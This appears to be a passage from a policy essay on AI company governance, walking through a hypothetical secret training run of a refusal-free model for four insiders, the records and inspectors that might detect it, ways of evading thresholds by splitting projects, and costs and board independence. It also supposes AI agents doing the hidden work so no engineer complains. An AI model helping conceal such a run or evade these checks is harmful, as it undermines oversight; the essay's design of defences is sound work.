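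### A secret training run, step by step

Suppose a chief executive wants a powerful model that only four people can use. The executive tells two trusted engineers to train it under the label "reliability testing", then give the four people a version without the usual refusals. Suppose also that the company spends $2 billion a month on computing. The training run would cost $300 million over 60 days and use 7.5 percent of the company's machines.

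| Record | Who sees it | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at 1 percent of a month's computing ($20 million) | Inspector and directors' staff | Day 4 | Ask what the run is for; pause it for 72 hours |
| Random check of machines | Inspector | Probably in the first week | The same |
| An engineer's complaint | Complaints officer | Any day, if an engineer speaks | Alert independent directors; protect the engineer |
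| Automatic stop at 5 percent ($100 million) | Safety committee | Day 20 | Approve or cancel the run |
| Bill from the data center | Inspector | Within about five weeks | Compare it with approved projects |
| List of people with access to the model | Inspector | The day the four get access | Close the accounts and preserve the records |

The engineers might split the run into ten projects with different labels. Each would then cost $500,000 a day and take 40 days to trigger a notice, and none would ever reach the automatic stop. The rule should therefore combine the costs of projects that share data, code or staff. Random checks also help. If the inspector picks 50 machines a week, the chance that none belongs to the run is 0.925 to the 50th power, or about 2 percent. The inspector must then compare what each machine is doing with its label.

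During the 72-hour pause, the safety committee would meet without the executive. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a secret project that the company feared a rival would copy. The executive would be allowed to hide such a project from most employees, but not from the independent directors, who could approve it and keep it secret. Otherwise, the directors could cancel the run, lock away the partly trained model and ask the full board to dismiss the executive. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, they would have written evidence to show the staff, and they should have agreed on a temporary successor long before.

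It is unclear whether current arrangements would catch this. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but this case involves no release. The committee also has a right to approve company actions on "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. Anthropic must notify its Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, but an executive's private use might not count as a transfer.

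The executive could also order someone to delete the records, so the system should copy them at once to storage that only the inspector controls, and raise an alarm if it finds any gap. AI agents might do the engineers' work, leaving nobody to complain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company's internal use of advanced AI could let it accumulate power undetected. It proposes different levels of access according to need, with a dedicated board and technical team to supervise internal use. Limits on access matter most when few humans take part, because the records may then be the only evidence of what happened.

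### Cost, delay, leaks and friendly directors

Forty inspectors and staff at $1 million each would cost $40 million a year, about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would be harder to find 40 people who could do the job and would rather inspect models than build them.

Delay is a more serious problem, since a competitor may not wait. Pausing the imaginary run for 72 hours would waste up to $15 million of computing, though the company could often give the machines other work. Most projects would only have to notify the committee, and a pause should end automatically if the committee does not meet in time. The committee would still slow the largest runs, but a mistake in those could do the most harm.

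Leaks may be a bigger risk with directors than with inspectors, because many directors have other businesses, while inspectors seldom need to see secret methods and can view them on the company's premises when they do. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined OpenAI in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such directors should stay out of decisions that affect their own companies.

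The hardest objection to answer is that executives may choose the directors who watch them. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, who now choose their own successors. Its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules allow this because the Trust controls the board. Publishing the Trust's governing agreement, which was still secret in early October, would at least let outsiders see who can change the rules. A company could also let an outside body choose one or two directors.

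But making directors impossible to remove also carries risks. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board after Unilever bought it, and seven US states later sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over the brand's politics. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune that these directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. Fixed terms would be a better balance, with early removal only for stated reasons and by a large majority.

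Owners who control a company can still repeal its internal rules. OpenAI's Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. A company that creates an inspector could promise the same notice before abolishing the post, which would give someone outside the company at least three weeks to object.
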